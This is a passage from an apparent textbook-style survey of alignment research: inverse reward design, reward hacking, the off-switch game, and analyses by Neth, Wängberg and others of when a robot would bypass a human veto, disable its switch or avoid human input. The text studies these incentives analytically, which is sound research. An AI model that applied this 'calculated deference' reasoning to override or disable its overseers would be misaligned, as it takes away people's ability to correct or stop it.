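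In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise all four kinds of terrain (target, dirt, grass and lava), but the designer had chosen the proxy for a map without lava. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors that agreed on the training map. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava. A robot using inverse reward design could work out that a proxy based on either sensor would have done equally well in training, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

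The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no feature for lava. It saw each cell as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the hidden terrain type. The designer's intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as one of the three familiar terrains, and the proxy reward was based on those labels.

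In the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, the robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot. The results were similar with raw numbers, even though the robot had no concept of lava. Every method did worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The inference also became harder because the robot had to plan with labels that were no longer a linear function of its observations.

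These results are weak evidence about human designers, since no people took part. In the first two conditions, the researchers drew the proxy at random. The robots that inferred Alice's objective also planned more cautiously than the literal robot, so the comparison changes two things at once.

### Why the robot keeps off the lava

The inference only leaves the robot unsure about lava. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and that a shortcut over one lava cell again saves 2 points.

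| | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −8 | +2 | +12 | +2 | −8 |
| Around it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises expected reward uses the average over its candidate objectives, so it crosses the lava. It would go around only if its average lava weight were below −2, which would require it to start out believing that unfamiliar terrain tends to be harmful. Alice's proxy gives it no reason to believe that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning this way would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

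Their robot plans for the worst case instead. It draws a sample of objectives from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest score on any of them is highest:

best path = argmax over ξ of (min over sampled *w* of *w* · φ(ξ)).

In the table, this robot goes round the lava, but it has no evidence about whether Alice would object to crossing. Its caution comes from the planning rule. By contrast, when a robot reads a rule against entering the ward, the rule itself can lower the expected value of going in.

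A second version takes the minimum separately at every step. Suppose the robot has sampled two objectives, one with lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other with the values reversed. A path over one cell of each scores 0 on both objectives, so the first version rates it at 0. The second version takes the lower value for each cell, −10, and so rates the path at −20. In the researchers' trials, the step-by-step version was much more reliable. They suggest this is because it needs only one sampled objective in which lava is bad, whereas the first version needs a single objective that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain.

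Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a strange cell that holds a pot of gold. A single sampled objective in which the cell is bad is enough to keep the robot away, however unlikely that objective is. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that a cell is worth +10 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth −10. If it samples 100 objectives, there is a 63% chance that the cell is bad in at least one of them. A larger sample makes the robot more likely to avoid the cell, even though it has learned nothing new.

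The other, less obvious drawback is that rewards have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every option's reward under one objective doesn't change which option ranks highest under that objective, but it can change which option has the best worst case across objectives. Suppose the robot must choose between a north and a south route and has sampled two objectives.

| | Objective A | Objective B | Worst case | Worst case relative to north |
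|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| South | 4 | 5 | 4 | −6 |

The robot goes south on the original numbers, but north if it measures each objective relative to what the north route would earn. A robot that maximised expected reward would go north in both cases.

The designers therefore have to choose a reference point for the robot. If they give the starting position a value of zero under every objective, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If they use the average features from the training map, it tends to fall back on the kind of behaviour it would have shown in training. They can also compare each path with all the others on the map. The training features worked best in Lavaland, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. The researchers chose their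 planning method after trying the alternatives in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, so the results for those two conditions may be somewhat too favourable.

### Asking the designer

If the robot can ask Alice what she wants, it has less need to assume the worst. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of questions in which the designer chooses between candidate reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the proxy until the assistant picks the best flight on offer, a non-stop one at $7. But the assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight during this process, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and it later buys a cheap one.

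Inverse reward design can infer from the final proxy only that the $7 flight was the best available. So the assistant offers Alice two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the one she wanted, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she minds flying overnight. Comparisons between worse options can reveal far more than a single choice of the best, because ten proxies can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways but allow only ten answers to which is best.

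The assistant asks whichever question it expects to be most informative about the true objective *w*. It measures this by

H(answer) − E[H(answer | *w*)],

where H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the part that would remain even if it knew her objective, because she sometimes answers inconsistently. If two options were equally good to her, the assistant couldn't predict her answer, but it wouldn't learn anything from the answer either.

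Mindermann and colleagues tried this on simulated flight bookings and on a grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. Questions with many options worked better at first, but questions with relatively few options did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five rounds, even when the researchers chose the options at random. The simulated designer made mistakes in exactly the way the robot assumed, with the same β, so these tests don't show how well the method works with real people. The robot also planned with the average of its posterior and had no worst-case rule to protect it where it was still unsure after the questions.

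Such questions don't solve the lava problem. Two reward functions that differ only in their lava weight produce the same behaviour on a map without lava, so Alice has no basis for choosing between them. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the robot could help design the training environments as well as the questions.

Designers can also supply more settings themselves. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let a designer write a separate proxy for each of several training maps. The robot combines them by multiplying their likelihoods:

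P(*w* | all proxies) ∝ P(*w*) × P(*v*₁ | *w*, map 1) × P(*v*₂ | *w*, map 2) × …

If one map has lava and another has grass, each proxy provides evidence about the terrain on its own map, and Alice doesn't have to find one set of weights that works on every map. If she copies weights from one map to the next, the robot will be overconfident because, as with the nurse's note, a copy adds no evidence.

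Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, writing a separate proxy for each setting took 51.4% less time than writing one proxy for all the settings. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour) in new settings. The advantage was clearest when each map contained some but not all of the relevant features. The researchers gave participants a path to reproduce instead of asking what they wanted, so the study did not test how hard it is to decide what good behaviour is.

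The grid study also helps answer whether the inference is useful without worst-case planning, which Lavaland left open. Ratner and colleagues compared two robots using the single proxies that people had written for all the maps together. One followed the proxy literally, while the other inferred a distribution over true objectives and planned with its average. The second had lower regret. Inference alone can therefore improve on the literal proxy, at least when the training maps contain the features that matter later.

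### Recent developments

Recent papers tend to develop one part of this approach at a time. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers a distribution over rewards from an expert's demonstrations and can learn Atari games from raw pixels. Since a robot can treat a proxy as a set of imaginary demonstrations, a method like this might extend inverse reward design beyond small grids.

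Bajgar and colleagues also measured how much caution reduces performance. On 100 random grids, they compared planning for the average reward with planning for the worst tenth of the reward functions in the posterior. On their scale, random behaviour scores 0 and the best behaviour under the true reward scores 100, although a policy can score above 100 under other reward functions in the posterior. The table shows the policies' scores under a reference posterior that is accurate but slow to compute.

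| Method used to infer the rewards | Planning for | Average score | Score in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reference method | Average | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slow reference method | Worst tenth | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| New, faster method | Average | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| New, faster method | Worst tenth | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the faster method, caution lost the robot nearly 17 points on average and gave it almost no protection, probably because the method is less accurate about unlikely rewards. Caution helped much more with an older method that was badly overconfident. Under the true reward, that method scored −22.2 when planning for the average, worse than random behaviour, and 36.7 when planning for the worst tenth.

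An agent can also plan for the worst case without a prior or a model of the designer. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* in the situations that a trusted *reference policy* visits. They then train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that fits this assumption. The assumption doesn't limit the true reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily bad, and the agent has a strong reason to avoid them. The reference policy is like Alice's training map, and the situations it never visits are like the lava.

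Their guarantee shows how the strength of the evidence affects the agent's caution. The agent's true improvement over the reference policy is at least

*r* × (proxy score) − √(1 − *r*²) × (penalty for departing from the reference policy),

with the proxy score measured relative to the reference policy's own. At *r* = 0.9 the two terms have weights of 0.9 and 0.44, so a good proxy score can justify a fairly large departure. At *r* = 0.3 the weights are 0.3 and 0.95, and the agent has little reason to depart at all.

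Liu and colleagues tested the approach in five settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model on human feedback. Their agents had better worst-case scores than agents trained with an earlier method that also penalises departures from a reference policy, and their true rewards were competitive. But the researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose *r*. They tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. A designer using inverse reward design has a similar difficulty choosing β and the prior.

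Other researchers study how proxies get written. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses questions about a designer's preferences to narrow down the acceptable weights, much as active inverse reward design does, but it keeps a region of weights that fit the answers instead of a probability for each. *RDA* (2026) describes an agent that writes a reward function from a person's instruction. A robot that received such a proxy would need a model of the program that wrote it, and might learn more from the original instruction. People can also use this kind of inference to study a machine. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) infer from a language model's behaviour which objectives it might be pursuing, so that auditors can check them.

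More basically, no method of inference can extract more information from a proxy than the designer put into it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that know their environment very well and maximise a fixed objective about outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent does worse than one acting with no information unless the designer has supplied an enormous amount of information. Part of the reason is that the agent may be unable to bring about a given outcome the designer has approved. If each outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the designer has to identify roughly a million acceptable ones.

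The theorem covers any objective that an agent constructs from a designer's message, so it would seem to apply to a robot that reads Alice's proxy once, computes the average of its posterior and maximises that from then on. But the theorem's conditions are severe. In its main version, learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas a robot in Lavaland that learns the weight of lava can apply it to every path. Marklund and colleagues suggest either limiting what the agent can do or letting it keep learning what its designers want while it acts, including by asking them about outcomes it is unsure of.

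## The off-switch game: letting a human veto an action

A robot that reads Alice's proxy once and then works alone has to guess whatever the proxy leaves open. If Alice is still there while it works, the robot can propose a plan and let her veto it. Whether it would ask her rather than just go ahead depends on what it expects to gain from her answer.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot have the same payoff, which depends on what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define such a game by adding to a Markov decision process a second actor and a hidden parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The values of θ and the starting state are drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state and choose an action. They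 then see each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ.

Researchers differ in how they use the terms "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" and "assistance game." In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell calls cooperative inverse reinforcement learning the simplest class of assistance games. He counts inverse reward design as an example because Alice moves first by writing a proxy reward and the robot then acts in a new environment. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits Fern and colleagues, who studied "hidden-goal" decision processes in 2014. Their model treated the human as part of the robot's environment, so it left out any reason the human might have to teach the robot.

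Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the human knows the robot is watching and can act to inform it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

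Suppose every degree of preference is equally likely beforehand, and this human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only the value of what she makes herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1.00, but a robot that takes this as a sign of a nearly even preference will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 from her own work to gain 3.2 from the robot's. She teaches and the robot learns without being told to, because they share a payoff.

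The robot can learn from the human's choice only if it knows how she chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's update depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Making one of each item signals a nearly even preference only because someone with a strong preference would have made two of the same item. Likewise, a veto is informative only if the human would have allowed a better plan.

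Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. The players don't have to track the game's whole history, so the game is much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though it can still be very hard. Most earlier experiments used small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

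### A proposal and a veto

The off-switch game reduces this to one exchange. It has the same three moves as the comparison with lightning, and *U* is again the plan's value to the human.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the plan | Payoff if the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the plan and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

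The human knows *U* but can't write down the full set of preferences behind it, so she can't give the robot a correct objective. The robot has a probability distribution over *U* and a model of how the human decides. The probability that she allows a plan worth *U* is π(*U*). If shutdowns came from lightning, or from a human whom the robot treats as a random event, π would be the same for every plan.

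The game lets the robot choose whether anyone can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell explains to Filan that the game is meant to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model has to include a way of bypassing it. Disabling the switch is one way, and keeping people away from it would be another.

The human in this game responds to a particular plan, which the hospital's designers couldn't do when they wrote their rule. With a 10% chance of harm, following the designers' rules earned the robot 0.71 on average. Suppose a night supervisor knows whether tonight's shortcut is harmful and vetoes it only if it is. If the robot proposes the shortcut and waits for her answer, it earns +1 in the nine cases out of ten where the shortcut is harmless and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9.

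A veto also removes much of the guesswork about what a restriction covers. If the robot proposes going through the laundry hatch, the supervisor can refuse even though the designers forgot to mention the hatch. She can also take into account a patient's urgent need for a drug. Her permission is informative too, whereas the absence of a rule may only mean nobody thought of the case. These advantages depend on her being available and understanding what the robot proposes.

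Deferring also commits the robot to the human's answer before it hears it. After reading a rule, by contrast, the robot weighs the rule against everything else it knows and makes its own choice. This makes no difference if the human always decides correctly, because the robot would want to follow her answer anyway. But if her answers can mislead, deferring may bind the robot to an answer it would otherwise have rejected.

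### The gain from waiting

If the robot waits, it receives *U* with probability π(*U*) and 0 otherwise. If it decides for itself, the best it can do is act when the average of *U* is positive and switch itself off when it is negative. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

A rational human allows the plan when *U* is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting then yields *U* for a good plan and 0 for a bad one, or max(*U*, 0). For any value of *U*, this is at least as large as *U*, which is what acting would yield, and at least as large as 0, which is what switching off would yield. Averages preserve both inequalities, so

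E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

and Δ is never negative.

To see when it is positive, compare waiting with each alternative. Waiting beats acting by the harm it avoids, which is the probability of a bad plan times the average harm such a plan would do. It beats switching off by the benefit it keeps, which is the probability of a good plan times its average benefit. The incentive is the smaller of the two:

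Δ = min{P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]}.

If the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad, both terms are positive and it strictly prefers to wait, however unequal the probabilities are. In the hospital, waiting beats acting by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and beats switching off by 0.9, so Δ is 0.5. If the robot were sure that the shortcut was harmless, Δ would be zero and it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

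In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice but doesn't know how much she would like it. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is worth 30 on average when she does. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

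Neth then makes Rob more confident by shifting the range to between −10 and 90, which gives a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel. In the last row of the table, Rob is even more confident.

| Possible values of the hotel | Book at once | Ask first | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

Rob still does best to ask in every row, but the benefit of asking shrinks much faster than his doubt. When the chance of a bad hotel falls from 40% to 10%, the benefit falls to a sixteenth of what it was, because bad hotels are both rarer and less bad. The benefit for a confident robot also depends on how bad the unlikely outcome is. If a plan is worth +40 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, waiting for a rational human beats acting by 10 on average.

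Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the incentive for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution, or bell curve. The incentive grows as the curve widens and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. With a mean of zero, it is about 0.4 times the standard deviation.

Even a small positive incentive improves on an earlier approach. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave the same. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists two other proposals, keeping an agent from ever learning that shutdown is possible and making it prefer being off. An agent that preferred being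 off would shut itself down as soon as it could do damage. Under the uncertainty approach, the robot keeps the switch working because it expects the human to use it well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that is certain to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Neth objects that real AI agents may not fit this description. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, and an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, like the cautious planners in inverse reward design, may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it.

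However, the case for waiting in the basic game doesn't depend on Good's assumptions. If the human never errs and her answer is binding, waiting does at least as well as either alternative for every possible value of *U*, so even a robot that plans for the worst case loses nothing by waiting. Neth's objection becomes relevant once the human's answers can be wrong.

### A human who makes mistakes

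Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has quite good information about what it should do and the toddler couldn't tell whether anything was wrong with its driving.

To study cases between the toddler and the perfectly rational human, they use a *noisily rational* human, who allows a plan with probability

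π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)).

This is the choice model used earlier for written rules and proxies, except that *U* is now divided by β, so a higher β means a less rational human rather than a more reliable one. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows without limit her choices approach a coin toss. With β = 5, she allows a plan only 55% of the time if it is worth +1, 88% of the time if it is worth +10, and almost always if it is worth +30.

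Suppose a plan is worth either +10 or −10 and β is 5. The human makes the right decision 88% of the time in both cases. At even odds, waiting is worth

0.5 × 0.88 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.12 × 10 = 3.8,

while acting and switching off are both worth 0. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
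| 50% | 0 | 3.8 | +3.8 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 |
| 88% | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 8.3 | −0.7 |

When the robot is 95% confident that a plan is good, it goes ahead without asking, because the human would save it 0.44 on average by stopping bad plans but lose it 1.13 by stopping good ones. If a good plan would help as much as a bad one would harm, the robot stops deferring once its confidence exceeds the probability that the human would judge the plan correctly. With a more rational human (β = 2), that threshold would be 99.3%.

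For a robot with a normal belief about *U*, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem splits the incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(C).

In the first term, π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to allow a plan when it is worth slightly more. The term is large when the robot is very unsure of the plan's value and the human's decisions closely track that value. In the second term, C is the event that the human corrects the robot by choosing something other than what the robot would have done alone. Each correction overrides the robot's best guess. If the correction carries no information about *U*, it loses |μ| on average by the robot's estimate.

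The formula follows from splitting E[π(*U*)*U*] into E[π(*U*)] × μ plus the covariance of π(*U*) and *U*, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Subtracting max(μ, 0) from the first term leaves −|μ| × P(C). If *U* is normally distributed, the covariance is σ² × E[π′(*U*)].

The same split works for the plan worth +10 or −10, even though its value isn't normally distributed, if π′ is the average slope between those two values, (0.88 − 0.12)/20, or about 0.038. At even odds the variance is 100 and the mean is 0, so the incentive is 100 × 0.038 − 0 = 3.8. At 95% confidence the variance is 19, the mean is 9, and the human corrects the robot about 16% of the time. The first term falls to 0.72 and the second, the mean times the correction rate, rises to 1.42, so the incentive is about −0.7.

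If the human's choices have nothing to do with *U*, as with lightning, the slope is zero and the robot has nothing to gain by waiting. If μ is zero, the second term vanishes, and waiting is best for any human whose choices track *U* at all. If μ is negative, the robot still proposes its plan when it is uncertain enough, but switches itself off when it is fairly sure the plan is bad and doubts the human's judgment.

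If the robot is certain of *U*, the variance is zero and only the loss from corrections remains. The incentive to wait is −*U*(1 − π(*U*)) for a good plan and *U*π(*U*) for a bad one. Neither can be positive, and each is zero only if the human is sure to decide correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this conclusion in a corollary, but their equation swaps the two cases. As printed, the incentive would never be negative, however badly the human chose.

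Wängberg and colleagues drop the assumption of a normal belief and let the human's errors follow any pattern. They show that the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average value of a good plan, the average value of a bad one, and how reliably the human judges each kind. Let *e* be the chance that she vetoes a good plan and *c* the chance that she vetoes a bad one. Acting is better than waiting when

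P(*U* ≥ 0) × *e* × E[*U* | *U* ≥ 0] > P(*U* < 0) × *c* × E[−*U* | *U* < 0].

The left side is the benefit she blocks by mistake and the right side is the harm she prevents. (Their paper prints the left side as a negative quantity, with her success rate on good plans in place of her error rate, so the printed condition could never hold. The version here comes from comparing the two expected values.)

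In Russell's example, where values range from −40 to 60, Rob does better to book without asking when 18*e* > 8*c*. If Alice refuses every hotel she would dislike, Rob does better to ask even if she also wrongly refuses up to 44% of the ones she would like. If values range from −10 to 90, a far lower rate of wrong refusals makes Rob book without asking.

The condition also shows that the two kinds of error have different effects. If Alice never refuses a hotel she would like, *e* is zero and Rob can't do better by booking at once, no matter how many bad hotels she lets through, because he would have booked those anyway. Wrong vetoes give a robot that is inclined to act a reason to bypass the human. For a robot that would otherwise switch itself off, that reason comes from wrong approvals.

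Filan calls this "calculated deference" because the robot defers only as long as its own estimates favour deferring, and he worries that such deference could be brittle if those estimates are wrong. He hopes for a robot that does what he wants even when it thinks he is making a mistake. The theorem does not produce such a robot. Under the theory, at 95% confidence and β = 5, the robot should bypass the human, and whether that is reasonable depends on where the 95% came from.

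### Why designers can't just add uncertainty

Because a robot has more incentive to defer when it is uncertain, designers might be tempted to make it more uncertain than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this with a designer who programs a robot without yet knowing who its customer will be. The designer knows how preferences vary across customers, and the robot will receive a noisy hint about what its customer wants. The designer can keep the robot unsure by programming it to treat the hint as noisier than it is.

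In the simulations, the robot was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful. The simulations also compared robots with one, four and eight possible actions. The more actions a robot had, the more value it lost in reaching a given incentive to defer.

When the robot has only one plan and the human is imperfect, the loss comes from asking the human too often. Suppose a robot should be 95% confident in a plan worth either +10 or −10, but its designers have made it only 80% confident. It expects 6.8 from waiting for the human and 6.0 from acting, so it waits. At the correct 95% confidence, waiting yields 8.3 on average, while acting would have yielded 9.0.

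With several plans, a robot that has learned to disregard the customer's hint also becomes worse at choosing what to propose. Suppose exactly one plan is worth +10, the rest are worth −10, and the hint picks out the good one 90% of the time. The robot can propose only one plan, and the human vetoes every bad one. Because the robot disregards the hint, it picks a plan at random.

| Number of plans | Use of the hint | Chance the proposal is good | Value of waiting | Incentive to defer |
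|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Trusts it | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | Disregards it | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | Trusts it | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | Disregards it | 12.5% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With two plans, the designer loses 4 points of value and strengthens the incentive by 4. With eight plans, the designer loses 7.75 points and strengthens the incentive by only 0.25. The human can't recover the lost value, because in this game she can refuse a poor proposal but can't suggest a better one.

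## Human signals that are mistaken, costly or poorly informed

In the basic off-switch game, the human always answers correctly, answering takes her no time or effort, and she knows everything the robot knows. Real supervisors often don't meet these conditions. Researchers have dropped the assumptions one at a time and found in each case that a robot that shares the human's payoff can still do better by not asking her.

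### Misleading answers

Neth returns to Rob, the assistant who is considering a hotel worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always matches her preference. Suppose instead that her answer is misleading with probability *e*, whichever she prefers. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, which is then worth 45 on average, but Rob books it only if she doesn't wrongly refuse. There is a 10% chance that she would dislike it, at an average loss of 5, and in that case Rob books it only if she wrongly approves. Deferring is therefore worth

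0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*,

which drops below 40 once *e* passes about 1.2%. The threshold depends heavily on how confident Rob was to begin with.

| Possible values of the hotel | Book at once | Defer | Error rate above which Rob books without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26*e* | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41*e* | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01*e* | 0.01% |

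If Alice ever misleads Rob, however rarely, he will go ahead without her when he is confident enough. Some errors may be technically fixable, such as Rob mishearing "yes" as "no". But Alice may also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically. Designers could program Rob to assume that she never misleads him, but Neth argues that an agent with such a poor model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

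Rob may be right to book. If *e* is 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, so Alice does better on average when he doesn't ask. Neth accepts this as long as Rob's prior is reasonable. But if the hotel's value really lies between −40 and 60, and Rob wrongly puts it between −10 and 90, he books even though asking would be worth 17.48 to Alice and booking only 10. The off-switch game was attractive because the designers didn't have to write down a correct objective. Neth argues that they now have to supply a good prior over human preferences instead, which is presumably just as hard.

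Neth's high-stakes case, borrowed from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan, and expects people's answers to mislead it occasionally, might carry it out without asking. But a robot that recognises how bad the plan could be will tolerate more errors before it stops asking. If a plan is worth +40 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, acting is worth 29.6 and deferring is worth 39.6 − 49.6*e*, where *e* is the rate at which people answer wrongly, so the robot keeps asking until *e* reaches about 20%. A robot would probably turn the sky orange without asking only if it underestimated how much people might mind and also doubted their answers.

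Neth shows that deference isn't guaranteed but doesn't estimate how often it would fail. He argues that misleading answers are too common for anyone to assume failures would be rare, and that one irreversible failure could be enough.

### Hearing an answer and abiding by it

Rob can lose by asking only because deferring binds him to the answer, which takes away the option of booking after Alice has refused.

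With *e* at 2%, a refusal lowers the chance that Alice would like the hotel from 90% to about 16%. Booking would still be worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about +2.8, so if Rob could choose freely after hearing her answer, he would book even if she refused. On average, he would get 40 by listening in this way and 39.68 by deferring. In this example, Rob stops deferring at exactly the error rate at which he would start to overrule her refusals. Neth calls an agent that listens like this "cold comfort", since it may hear a refusal and carry on.

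Other sources of information create a similar problem. Clark notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out that an agent able to get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch and learn before deciding. Suppose Rob can consult Alice's past hotel reviews, which mislead him only 1% of the time and which he is free to ignore. Reading them first is worth 40.09, more than booking at once or deferring to Alice. Her veto is secure only while she is the best source of information about what she wants, or while Rob cannot bypass it.

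### Agents that would rather not know

Good's theorem about free information concerns an agent that can either choose an act *f* now or first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence *E* is true. In symbols, it states that

Σ P(*E*) × max over *f* of E[*f* | *E*] ≥ max over *f* of E[*f*].

The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Whatever the agent learns, it can still pick the act it would have picked without learning, so it picks a different one only when it expects to gain.

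The theorem requires that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and that learning changes neither the available acts nor their utilities. Deferring to Alice violates the last condition because it removes an act. Neth adds that a proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob might even have a reason to steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

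Neth then describes three kinds of agent that can refuse free information even when nothing binds them to it. To illustrate, suppose the hotel is worth +45 with probability 0.9 and −5 otherwise.

The first kind gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *Risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by some function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose that Rob's function squares the chance. Booking at once is then worth −5 + 0.9² × 50 = 35.5. If he listens to an Alice who misleads him 2% of the time, he will book after a "yes" but not after a "no". That leaves him with −5 in 0.2% of cases, 0 in 11.6% and +45 in 88.2%, which is worth

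−5 + 0.998² × 5 + 0.882² × 45 ≈ 35.0.

So Rob would rather not hear Alice's answer, because he gives a lot of weight to the chance that a misleading refusal will make him pass up a good hotel. If she never misled him, listening would be worth 36.45 and he would want to hear from her.

The second kind has *imprecise probabilities*, meaning a range of probabilities where the evidence doesn't support a single number. Suppose Rob has no idea how reliable Alice's answers are, so that *e* could be anything from 0 to 1, and he judges each act by its lowest expected value over that range. After a "yes", she might always say the opposite of what she wants, and after a "no", she might always be truthful, so in both cases the lowest expected value of booking is −5 and he does nothing. Booking is worth 40 before he asks, and he can foresee that hearing either answer would leave him with nothing.

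The third kind doubts its own reasoning. If Alice never errs, but Rob thinks there is a chance *m* that he will treat her answer as its opposite, listening is worth 40.5 − 41*m*, so he again does better to book at once if *m* is above 1.2%. Such doubts would be reasonable, because exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the travelling salesperson problem, and no program can do it at all for some continuous quantities. Neth adds that any physical system can malfunction, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would know this about itself.

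Designers might respond by building only agents that maximise expected utility. But many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and Neth suggests they may want their assistants to be too. Designers who use inverse reward design have another reason to want a cautious robot, because worst-case planning keeps it off the lava. The same caution could make it less willing to consult a human who might mislead it.

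### The price of asking

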